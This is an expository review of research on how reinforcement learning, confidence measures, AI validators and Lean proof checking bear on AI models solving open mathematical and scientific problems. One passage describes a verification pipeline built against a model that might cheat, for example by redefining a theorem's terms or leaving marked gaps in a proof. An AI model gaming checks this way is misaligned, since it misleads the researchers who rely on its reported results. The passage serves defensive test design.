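AlphaGo provided an early hint that reinforcement learning can make a model less useful for search. Reinforcement learning produced a second policy network that beat the first in more than 80% of games when neither used search, but the first worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

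#### Questions gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, looked for the same drawback in language models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for correct ones. For each question, they drew up to 8,192 samples on mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles from a model before and after this training. A question counted as solved if at least one sample passed.

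One of the trained models came from ProRL, a method of unusually long training that its developers had said expands what models can solve. Four of those developers also worked on *The Invisible Leash*. The table shows results for the model's second version, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both the starting model and the trained one | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
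| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

The trained models were much more reliable on a single attempt. On a hard graph-colouring task, for example, ProRL raised the success rate from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per question both the starting model and the trained model solved every question. On a task about counting legs, the trained model's success rate was 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model's rose from 4% to 40%. Wu and colleagues compared eight trained models with their starting points and found that losses exceeded gains in all eight, although the gap was small for some (four losses and three gains in one case).

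Some of these changes are due to luck. A model with a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each sample will fail on all 8,192 samples about 37% of the time. But luck alone would split the ProRL model's 223 changes about evenly, and the actual split was 175 to 48.

Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. Many of the checks looked only at the final answer, and Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances can affect results when many answers are sampled. The answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If faulty reasoning produces the right number once in 1,000 attempts, 8,192 samples will almost certainly include a lucky guess. The starting models gave more varied answers, which makes lucky guesses more likely, so they may never have really solved some of the questions "lost" in training. Lucky guesses would not explain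 losses on tasks where guessing is hard.

Further training doesn't always cause this loss, either. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same problems, then tested it with 256 samples per question. After training on worked solutions, the model solved at least as many questions as before on all six mathematics tests. After reinforcement learning, it solved fewer on four of them.

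In a separate test with 32 samples per question, training raised ProRL's average accuracy on mathematics from 54.5% to 65.4%. The entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, but its average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52. A detector based on token entropy would therefore rate the model as less certain after training, while one based on agreement among final answers would rate it as more certain.

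#### How many successes a model needs to see

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested the mechanism in a small artificial world where they controlled everything the model had learned. In one of their puzzles, a key normally opens a locked chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A failed try with the key looks the same in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer is the better choice once that probability passes 44%, which happens at the second failure.

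The researchers trained small models from scratch on nine million games by a scripted player that switched tools with these probabilities. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 10% and 77%. The models won more often, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence.

The researchers then made early switching rare in the training games. When it occurred in 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten training runs with small groups learned to switch. When it occurred in at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, training cut the already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

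This is because the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and this kind of training raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. Before training, the researchers calculated the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch, and this number predicted whether a run would learn to switch. A run had a 1 in 10 chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups expected, an even chance with 35, and a 9 in 10 chance with 80.

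If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/10,000, the repeated-sampling formula gives a group of 16 a 0.16% chance of containing a success. The study's usual budget was 102,400 attempts, or 6,400 groups of 16, so about 10 groups would contain a success, and the model would learn to give the answer in roughly one run in ten. An even chance of learning it would take about 350,000 attempts. With a good verifier, 10,000 samples are usually enough to find the answer once, so finding an answer can take far fewer attempts than teaching the model to give it.

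By this account, the limit on what reinforcement learning can reach depends on how many attempts the budget allows. With four or eight times as many attempts, the model learned the switch in 15 of 20 runs, up from none with the original number. In most runs, it learned to switch either for all nine of the test puzzles' rules or for none. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule where the model had never tried switching during training, because it had learned a general habit from its successes on other rules.

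The threshold of 35 applies only to this world and these settings. The models had at most 85 million parameters. The puzzles all shared one pattern, which probably helped the habit spread.

#### Credit for partial answers

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue that the supposed limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The answer is 117.

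| Training | Success rate, ordinary model | Success rate, model first trained to avoid the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 0% |
| Reward only for the right final answer | 10.2% | 0% |
| Reward for each correct part of the solution | 92.2% | 0% |

Rewarding partial progress made a large difference, as it does in evolutionary search, and some of the model's solutions differed from the one the researchers had on file. But a success rate of 3.9% is within the base policy's reach by the standard of *The Invisible Leash*, since 128 samples would include a right answer more than 99% of the time. Where the success rate started at zero, it stayed there, although the model learned to produce some of the parts. Clay and colleagues have better evidence from a simpler task, producing an exact film quotation. A reward for getting closer to the target raised one small model's success rate from about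 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for an all-or-nothing reward.

To reward partial progress on the AIME problem, the researchers used another model to look for five key parts of the known solution. This method can't be applied directly to discovery because nobody can list the key parts of a solution that hasn't been found.

The three studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In all three, training strengthened what the model was already succeeding at, and the outcome depended on how often it succeeded and what counted as success. This explains how AlphaGo Zero could start from random play. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two very weak players produce a result to learn from, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. A language model that fails at an open problem 10,000 times in a row has no success to learn from.

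Some open problems have a measure of partial progress. A proof that 45% of the relevant zeta zeros lie on the critical line would have improved on the published 41.6%, and a proof of 50% would have improved on that, so a program could reward each step without anyone knowing the final answer. A conjecture that is simply true or false has no such measure, so a search has to rely on related results or on a model's estimate of which partial proofs are promising.

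## Testing confidence on questions nobody has answered

Every measure of a detector's performance, such as AUROC or precision, requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong. An open problem has no answer key, so when a model first answers one, nobody can yet say whether a detector was right to flag the answer. To learn how detectors perform on discoveries, researchers need another way to find out which new claims are true.

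### Substitutes for an answer key

The easiest substitute for unanswered questions is a set of hard questions whose answers the testers keep hidden. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. To find a good way of judging answers to them, they first tested methods on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that experts wrote along with the answers. They then tested the same methods on 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers, and accuracy was similar. But people had answered those 30 too, so the comparison doesn't show that a method works equally well on questions nobody has answered.

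*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. A correct proof is therefore new to the written record, though not to the mathematician who contributed the problem. Reviewing the proofs takes a lot of work. In the second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each, and the organizers would have to repeat the process for every new system.

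Researchers can also test a model against results published after its training ended. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 398 theorems from 138 papers at two 2026 conferences on theoretical computer science and learning theory. If models were reciting proofs from their training text, they should do worse on theorems that appeared after their knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting proved 22.1% of the older theorems and 26.5% of the newer ones in at least one of five runs, and seven of the ten model settings did better on the newer theorems. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't rule out recitation. The approach also covers only what people have found, so a correct result that nobody has published counts as a failure, as unreported chemical formulas did in the experiments on singletons and discovery.

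Outside mathematics, checking a new claim may require an experiment. Researchers tested the fish-oil hypothesis within two years, but the result was mixed. Even clear results can be wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 new claims, 100 of them true, with experiments that confirm 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. They would confirm 80 true claims and 45 false ones, so 36% of the confirmed claims would be false. A detector that correctly flagged those 45 claims as false would appear to have raised false alarms about real discoveries.

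Formal proof gives the most reliable labels, and often the fastest, but only for claims that someone can prove in a language such as Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that formalizing a result is an extra burden for an AI system. A model may find a correct argument and still fail the test because it can't write it in Lean. A failed attempt also leaves the claim unlabeled, since the claim could still be true or false.

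### Predicting which problems a model can solve

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used formal proof to test a model's confidence on open problems in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with differential equations. On 12 August 2026, they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures, 50 obscure and 50 fairly well known, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave its chance of success on each, from 0.50 to 0.99. It then worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web search, mathematical software and other copies of itself as reviewers.

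The researchers left 13 of the 100 problems out of their main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model stated its chances, six published by other people and two found by the model while compiling the list. The other five had faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, which would have meant about 54 solutions.

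| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, where a solved problem counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0. Lower is better, and the model scored 0.351. It would have scored better by forecasting 50% for every problem (0.25) or 10% for every problem (about 0.093), though neither forecast contains any information about individual problems.

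The model did better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, but this figure is very uncertain. There were only nine solutions, and one argument solved two linked problems while another approach solved three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for links between problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. Eight of the nine solutions were also in the obscure half of the list, and the one in the better-known half had a stated probability of 0.50, the lowest possible.

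The paper doesn't record how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on the problems it rated highly, the ratings would have helped cause the successes they predicted.

The design may also exaggerate the model's overconfidence. If a model could find only forty problems with a 50% chance of success, it would have to overstate its chances on the other sixty to supply the 100 requested. Nearly half of the 87 problems had stated chances in the 0.50s, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

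Letting the model choose the problems has a similar effect. If every open problem in a field had a 10% chance of being solved, and a model's estimates varied around 10% without being too high on average, every estimate above 50% would still be an overestimate. The gap between 0.617 and 0.103 therefore doesn't show how overconfident the model would be about problems someone else had picked. The study also has no data on problems the model would have put below 0.50.

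Some of the high ratings seem to have come from mistaking a promising reduction for a proof. The model gave a 0.85 chance to a conjecture about a curved surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of explicit quantities but could not prove them, so the problem remained open.

### What a cut-off at 0.75 keeps

A mathematician with limited time might let the model work only on problems it gives itself at least a 0.75 chance of solving. In this study, the model solved four of the 17 problems that met this cut-off (23.5%) and five of the 70 that did not (7.1%). The cut-off would therefore have excluded five of the nine solutions.

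The stated chances in the paper make it possible to compare other cut-offs.

| Lowest chance kept | Problems kept | Solutions kept | Share of kept problems solved | Share of all solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87 | 9 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 45 | 7 | 16% | 78% |
| 0.70 | 26 | 6 | 23% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 17 | 4 | 24% | 44% |
| 0.80 | 9 | 3 | 33% | 33% |

In hindsight, a cut-off of 0.70 looks better than 0.75 because it keeps two more solutions at almost the same success rate, but two solutions are too few to base a rule on. Even the benefit of the 0.75 cut-off could be luck, since a random choice of 17 problems would include at least four of the nine solutions about 7% of the time.

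The cut-off might also lose fewer solutions than it seems to. Three of the five it drops build on results that the model proved for problems above the cut-off, so someone who worked only on those 17 problems might well have gone on to find these three solutions too. The other two, with stated chances of 0.50 and 0.55, had no such link.

These numbers measure the model's confidence that it can solve a problem, not its confidence that a finished answer is right. A model can be right to give itself a 10% chance of finding a proof and also right to be almost certain that the proof is valid once it has one. So the five dropped solutions are not cases of a detector wrongly flagging new truths, because the model had no answers to flag when it stated its chances.

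### Confidence in a finished proof

The task in *TCSAlgBench* is closer to what a detector does. Each model received a theorem and the earlier papers the theorem relies on, but not the proof. The model then wrote its own proof and reported a confidence from 0 to 1 while doing so. Three runs of GPT-5.5 judged the proof, which counted as accepted if at least two passed it. The theorems were already established, so the open question was whether the model's proof was valid.

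Yang and colleagues compared confidence with acceptance by sorting each model's *N* proofs into groups with similar confidence. Their calibration error is

√( Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² ),

where *n*ₖ is the number of proofs in group *k*, *a*ₖ is the share accepted and *c*ₖ is the average confidence. In the table, "high", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons, from least to most.

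| Model and setting | Calibration error | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 17.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 19.1% | 10.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest errors, but this doesn't mean that it can tell its good proofs from its bad ones. Compare two imaginary models that each get eight of 398 proofs accepted:

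- The first gives every proof a confidence of 2%. Its calibration error is almost zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for choosing which proofs to read.
- The second gives 50% to 40 proofs, which include all eight good ones, and 0% to the rest. Its calibration error is 9.5%, because only 20% of those 40 proofs are good. But its AUROC is 0.96, and a reader who checks just the 40 will find every good proof.

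The real figures suggest that Opus 4.8 is more like the first model. The calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and the overall acceptance rate, so the model's average confidence at the "high" setting was at most 3.7%. Yang and colleagues don't report an AUROC, and they acknowledge that the low calibration errors don't show that the model can identify its rare accepted proofs.

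GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 12 percentage points of its acceptance rate at all three settings, whereas the average confidence of a version of the same model was 51 points too high on the geometric conjectures. The difference may arise because judging a finished proof is easier than predicting whether one will be found. It may also arise because the model chose the conjectures itself, and neither study separates the two explanations.

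Acceptance is only another model's opinion. An author checked ten accepted proofs, and all ten were correct. That is weak evidence, because if a quarter of accepted proofs were wrong, ten random ones would still all be correct about 6% of the time. The check also doesn't measure how many correct proofs the judges rejected.

In a further experiment, one system split each theorem into smaller claims and used GPT-5.5's estimates of how solvable each claim was to guide a tree search for a proof. It proved 96 theorems in five runs, compared with 93 for a simpler system that split theorems without the tree search. Yang and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have been too poorly calibrated to help much.

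### Models and experts as judges

Nie and colleagues studied 2025 models as judges, which they call validators. The validators first check whether an answer addresses the question, then whether its facts and logic hold up, and finally whether it is correct. The most precise version used two models and accepted an answer only if it passed every check. On 500 answers to the stand-in questions, it had a precision of 40% and a recall of 25%.

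The reported percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right, and that the validator accepted 40 answers, 16 of them right. It therefore rejected 49 right answers. Its verdicts were correct for 85.4% of the answers, compared with the 87% it would have achieved by rejecting every answer.

Stricter checking didn't reliably help. When OpenAI's o3 did all the judging, repeating each check five times instead of three reduced precision from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%.

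The validator accepted answers to 144 questions that really were unsolved. People were able to check 91 of these answers and found ten right, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator did not detect. Precision may have been lower than on the stand-in questions because right answers were rarer. A validator that accepts 25% of right answers and 5.5% of wrong ones, as the most precise version did on the stand-ins, would have a precision of 11% if only about 3% of all the answers it judged were right.

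Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) had better results with *ProofCouncil*, a newer system that works only on mathematics. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises a proof while another copy criticizes it. The system presents the proof as a solution only if a fresh copy of the critic, which hasn't seen the earlier drafts, also accepts it. On one First Proof problem, the original critic accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, but fresh copies rejected them all.

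The team ran the system on 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and received 21 expert reviews.

| Expert's verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, still being checked | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier problem than the one intended | 2 |

No reviewer reported that a claimed solution to the stated problem was false. Nine problems had no review, and reviewers can miss errors, but this result is still far better than that of the UQ validators, where 81 of the 91 checked answers that passed were wrong.

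The critic made errors of both kinds on First Proof. It accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the cited papers don't support. On another problem, it rejected the proof at every stage, but the human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. This second error was close to a false alarm on a new truth, because the solution was not in the literature.

Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the faulty proof again. Given only the proof, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it recognized that a substantial part was missing and recommended major revisions. The model recognized how serious the error was only after it had a correct solution to compare against, and an open problem has no known solution.

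### How often models solve open problems

A judge's usefulness depends on how many of the answers it judges are right. Announcements of solved problems don't reveal this, because they usually leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, fixes the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from the Erdős problems open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

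A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. With these included, the model settled five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. The average of 3% therefore combines a few problems that the model solves nearly every time with many that it may never solve.

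These scores soon became outdated as a guide to what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it can't be compared with a model's score on the benchmark.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for that release and reported results on 372. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000. Within four days, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

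| Test | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Selected Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 (3%) |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 (6%) |
| Geometric conjectures that the model chose | 87 | 9 (10%) |
| Researchers' problems with an expert review, *ProofCouncil* | 21 | 5 (24%), possibly 7 |

The rates depend on who chose the problems, how hard they were and how much computation the model used, so the table isn't a ranking of systems. But in all four tests, most attempts failed.

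### How a machine-checked proof settles a claim

A proof in Lean is a long series of steps, each of which applies a fixed rule to axioms, definitions or earlier results. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test for a model that might try to cheat. It works as follows:

1. The testers keep a trusted copy of the conjecture in Lean.
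2. The model works in a sealed environment without internet access and submits only its Lean text.
3. A program called Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem, and every definition it depends on, matches the trusted copy. This stops a model from making a theorem easy by redefining one of its terms.
4. Comparator confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A gap that the model has marked to fill in later counts as an extra axiom, so the proof fails.
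5. The kernel replays the whole proof from the beginning.

None of these steps uses the model's confidence, so the kernel's result for a proof is the same whether the model reported 1% or 99%. The testers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment, but they don't have to trust the model or follow its argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong, so experts had good reason to be suspicious. Levent Alpöge released the proof as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), an AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it "unreadable". He is still trying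 to understand the mathematics behind the proof. But within a day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in it.

A readable proof can be less certain than an unreadable one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared at about the same time. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

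OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came with a machine-checked Lean proof. The result contradicted what many computer scientists expected, whereas the machine-checked result on the Riemann hypothesis matched what mathematicians expected. People soon understood this argument, and researchers had published simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's post on the refutation.

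Neither result shows how a detector would have treated the claim before the check. Working that out would require the model's samples or token probabilities from that stage, but Epoch AI says AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results.

Some claims are easy to check without Lean. While compiling its list of conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra refuted one that says a certain weighted surface area is below 2 for every convex shape in any number of dimensions. For a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 2*a*, the weighted area is

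2*d* × e^(−*a*²/4) × erf(*a*/2)^(*d*−1),

where erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics. With *d* = 9 and *a* = 2.4, this comes to about 2.01, so the conjecture is false. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the arithmetic.

A Lean proof can also depend on assumptions. Mathlib doesn't yet contain some of the tools of geometric analysis, so for eight of the nine conjectures that the model solved, the Lean proof assumes certain geometric facts, which Khaitan and colleagues list. The kernel guarantees that the conclusion follows from these facts, but not that the facts are true.

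### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Shortly before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof, which Torres lists. Software can answer two of them, whether the code compiles and whether it proves the claimed theorem. Another is about bugs in Lean's kernel, which are unlikely to go unnoticed if people run several independently written checkers. The remaining question, whether the theorem as written in Lean matches what mathematicians meant, requires someone who understands the subject.

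This is a small job for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had a statement of it. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is similar. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for tricks. A certificate still covers only the statement that the checkers tested. Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions, but the certificate issued the next day was for the ordinary Riemann hypothesis.

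Less famous problems carry more risk. Two of the five faulty statements in the study of 100 conjectures led to answers that were correct but useless. One conjecture concerned an equation containing a quantity raised to the power *a*, and said that for every *a* outside a certain range, any suitable solution must be quadratic. The statement forgot to exclude *a* = 0. Anything positive raised to the power 0 is 1, which makes the equation true for every suitable function, so the model could offer

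*f*(*x*, *y*) = (*x*² + *y*²)/2 + *x*⁴

as a counterexample. Lean accepted the proof, and the statement as written is false. The problem that the mathematicians meant to ask is still open.

Khaitan and colleagues checked for translation mistakes by having one model turn each Lean statement back into English, without correcting anything, and another compare the result with the original. This caught two errors in earlier drafts, including a missing condition that would have made part of one theorem empty. But the faulty conjecture passed the check, because its Lean version accurately translated an English statement that was already wrong.

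Answers to the wrong question are common. They account for two of the 11 problems that the model answered after stating its chances, two of the 21 *ProofCouncil* reviews, and most of the technically correct answers in the earlier study of 700 Erdős problems. A better confidence score wouldn't help in these cases, because the model correctly answers the question as written.

Checking that formal statements match the original problems is also slow to automate. Yang and colleagues used AI to translate their 398 theorems into Lean, and only 221 of the translations passed automated checks of their meaning. About 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with complete Lean proofs, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom himself read each of the 18 statements that software had translated. He took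 the other 50 from a public library of formal conjectures, choosing the version closest to the original problem when there were several.

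## What filtering on uncertainty keeps and what it discards

A formal proof settles a claim, but few claims come with one, and most other checks take time or money. Someone with a thousand new claims from a model has to choose which to check. One obvious method is to drop the claims for which the model's uncertainty is highest.

### A thousand claims

Suppose a model produces 1,000 new claims, 20 of them correct, and a filter on the model's uncertainty passes 60% of the correct claims and 10% of the rest.

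| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All claims** | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| **Kept** | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| **Discarded** | 8 | 882 | 0.9% |

Someone who can check only 110 claims will find 12 discoveries with this filter, compared with about two if they pick claims at random. But the filter also discards eight discoveries, and nobody will notice unless someone checks the discarded claims. About nine in ten of the claims it keeps are still wrong.

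A pass rate of 60% for right answers may be an overestimate. In the study of 100 conjectures, a cut-off of 0.75 dropped five of the nine that the model solved, and the most precise UQ validator rejected three-quarters of the right answers.

### When a claim is worth testing

A claim is worth testing if its chance of being right, multiplied by the value of a confirmed discovery, exceeds the cost of the test:

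*p* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*V*.

Suppose each discovery is worth $100,000 and a test always gives the right verdict. The table shows the net gain from two policies.

| Cost of one test | Test all 1,000 | Test the 110 kept | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,900,000 | $1,189,000 | Test everything |
| $1,500 | $500,000 | $1,035,000 | Test the kept claims |
| $5,000 | −$3,000,000 | $650,000 | Test the kept claims |
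| $20,000 | −$18,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | Test nothing |

At $100 a test, the filter saves $89,000 in tests but loses $800,000 in discoveries. Filtering makes sense only if a test costs more than about $900, the average value of a discarded claim (0.9% of $100,000). Above about $10,900, the average value of a kept claim, testing the kept claims isn't worthwhile either.

People seldom know the dollar value of a discovery, but the rule requires only a rough ratio. Checking a finished Lean proof takes almost no compute, so the model's uncertainty is no reason to discard it. Clinical trials are so expensive that someone has to choose which hypotheses to test.

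A cheap first check can also replace the filter. Suppose a $50 check passes every correct claim and 20% of the wrong ones, and a full test costs $5,000. Checking all 1,000 claims and then fully testing the 216 that pass would gain $870,000, compared with $650,000 from filtering on uncertainty.

### Blocking answers

Many filters block an answer before the user can see it and decide whether to use it. In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple such filter on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. A model answered each question twice and then judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, the software returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

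The scores in the *Nature* article imply the following shares of all questions.

| Model | Right, without and with blocking | Wrong, without and with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

Blocking Gemini 3 Pro's uncertain answers removed about two-thirds of its errors and one in seven of its right answers. This raised the share of its answers that were right from 72% to 87%. Most people with factual questions would accept losing some right answers to avoid that many errors.

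The filter would help much less with the thousand new claims, even at the same pass rates. It would keep about 17 of the 20 correct claims and about 315 wrong ones, so only 5% of the kept claims would be right.

Those pass rates probably wouldn't carry over anyway, because models are less confident on hard questions even when they are right. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) measures confidence by how far a model's token probabilities are from a uniform distribution. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence fell as the problems got harder, for both correct and incorrect answers. A threshold chosen on easy questions will therefore reject a larger share of the correct answers to hard ones.

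### Majority voting

Majority voting also filters answers, by keeping the most common of several samples and discarding the rest. This usually improves accuracy. In Kang and colleagues' tests on the same set of problems, voting over 64 samples was right 63% of the time, compared with 49% for a single answer.

Voting helps on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one. If 30% of a model's samples are right but 40% agree on one wrong answer, a vote over many samples is almost always wrong, so it does worse than a single sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting backfired for two small models on 56.6% and 65.7% of 198 hard science questions. The second model was close to chance even without voting.

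Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters, each more likely right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that this guarantee fails when the voters' errors are correlated. Samples from one model often share errors, and on a hard question each sample may also be more likely wrong than right.

Researchers measure how often voting discards correct answers by comparing it with an oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever the samples contain one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Bertalanič in which the gap between the two was as large as 32.3 percentage points. The gap can be that wide because a correct answer may appear in the samples too rarely to win the vote. If each sample has a 10% chance of being right, 16 samples will include a right answer 81% of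 the time, but it will seldom win. No real selector can count on closing the gap, because the oracle needs the answer key.

Better selection can't recover every missed answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 responses per problem from each of three open models on 150 competition problems. When the majority vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. When they tried to override the vote, more reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer, but writing and running a program corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement they tried.

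Without an outside check like that, favouring rarer answers can easily reduce accuracy. Kang and colleagues scored each answer by the average confidence of the samples that gave it, however few there were. Accuracy fell from 47% with eight samples to 33% with 64, presumably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare wrong answer with unusually high confidence. When they used confidence only to weight the votes, accuracy was 64%, slightly better than with plain voting.

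A model can also learn to find correct minority answers. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a small model trained to read a set of candidate solutions and write a final answer. The model beat majority voting on four sets of competition problems. But it was trained on problems with known answers, so this result doesn't show that it would recognize a correct answer to an open problem.

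### Training that rewards confidence

Filtering affects one batch of answers, while training changes the model's future answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that their confidence measure could guide reinforcement learning, though they did not test this. Their formulas imply that adjusting the model's raw token scores to increase confidence raises a token's probability only if that probability is above Σ*p*², the sum of the squares of all the tokens' probabilities.

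For example, three candidate tokens might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sum of their squares is 0.46, so training raises the probability of the first token, which is above 0.46, and lowers the other two, which are below it. The calculation does not depend on whether a token is correct, so if the right answer is the token at 0.3, training makes it less probable.

This training raises accuracy if the model's probabilities are calibrated, because the model learns to always choose the most probable token, which is right more often than any other. But it then misses the right answer whenever that answer is a less probable token. Rewarding only answers that pass a check would instead make the token with probability 0.3 more likely whenever it was sampled and correct.

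### Penalties for wrong answers

The usual way to stop a test from rewarding guesses is to subtract *L* points for each wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question so that the model can adjust to it.

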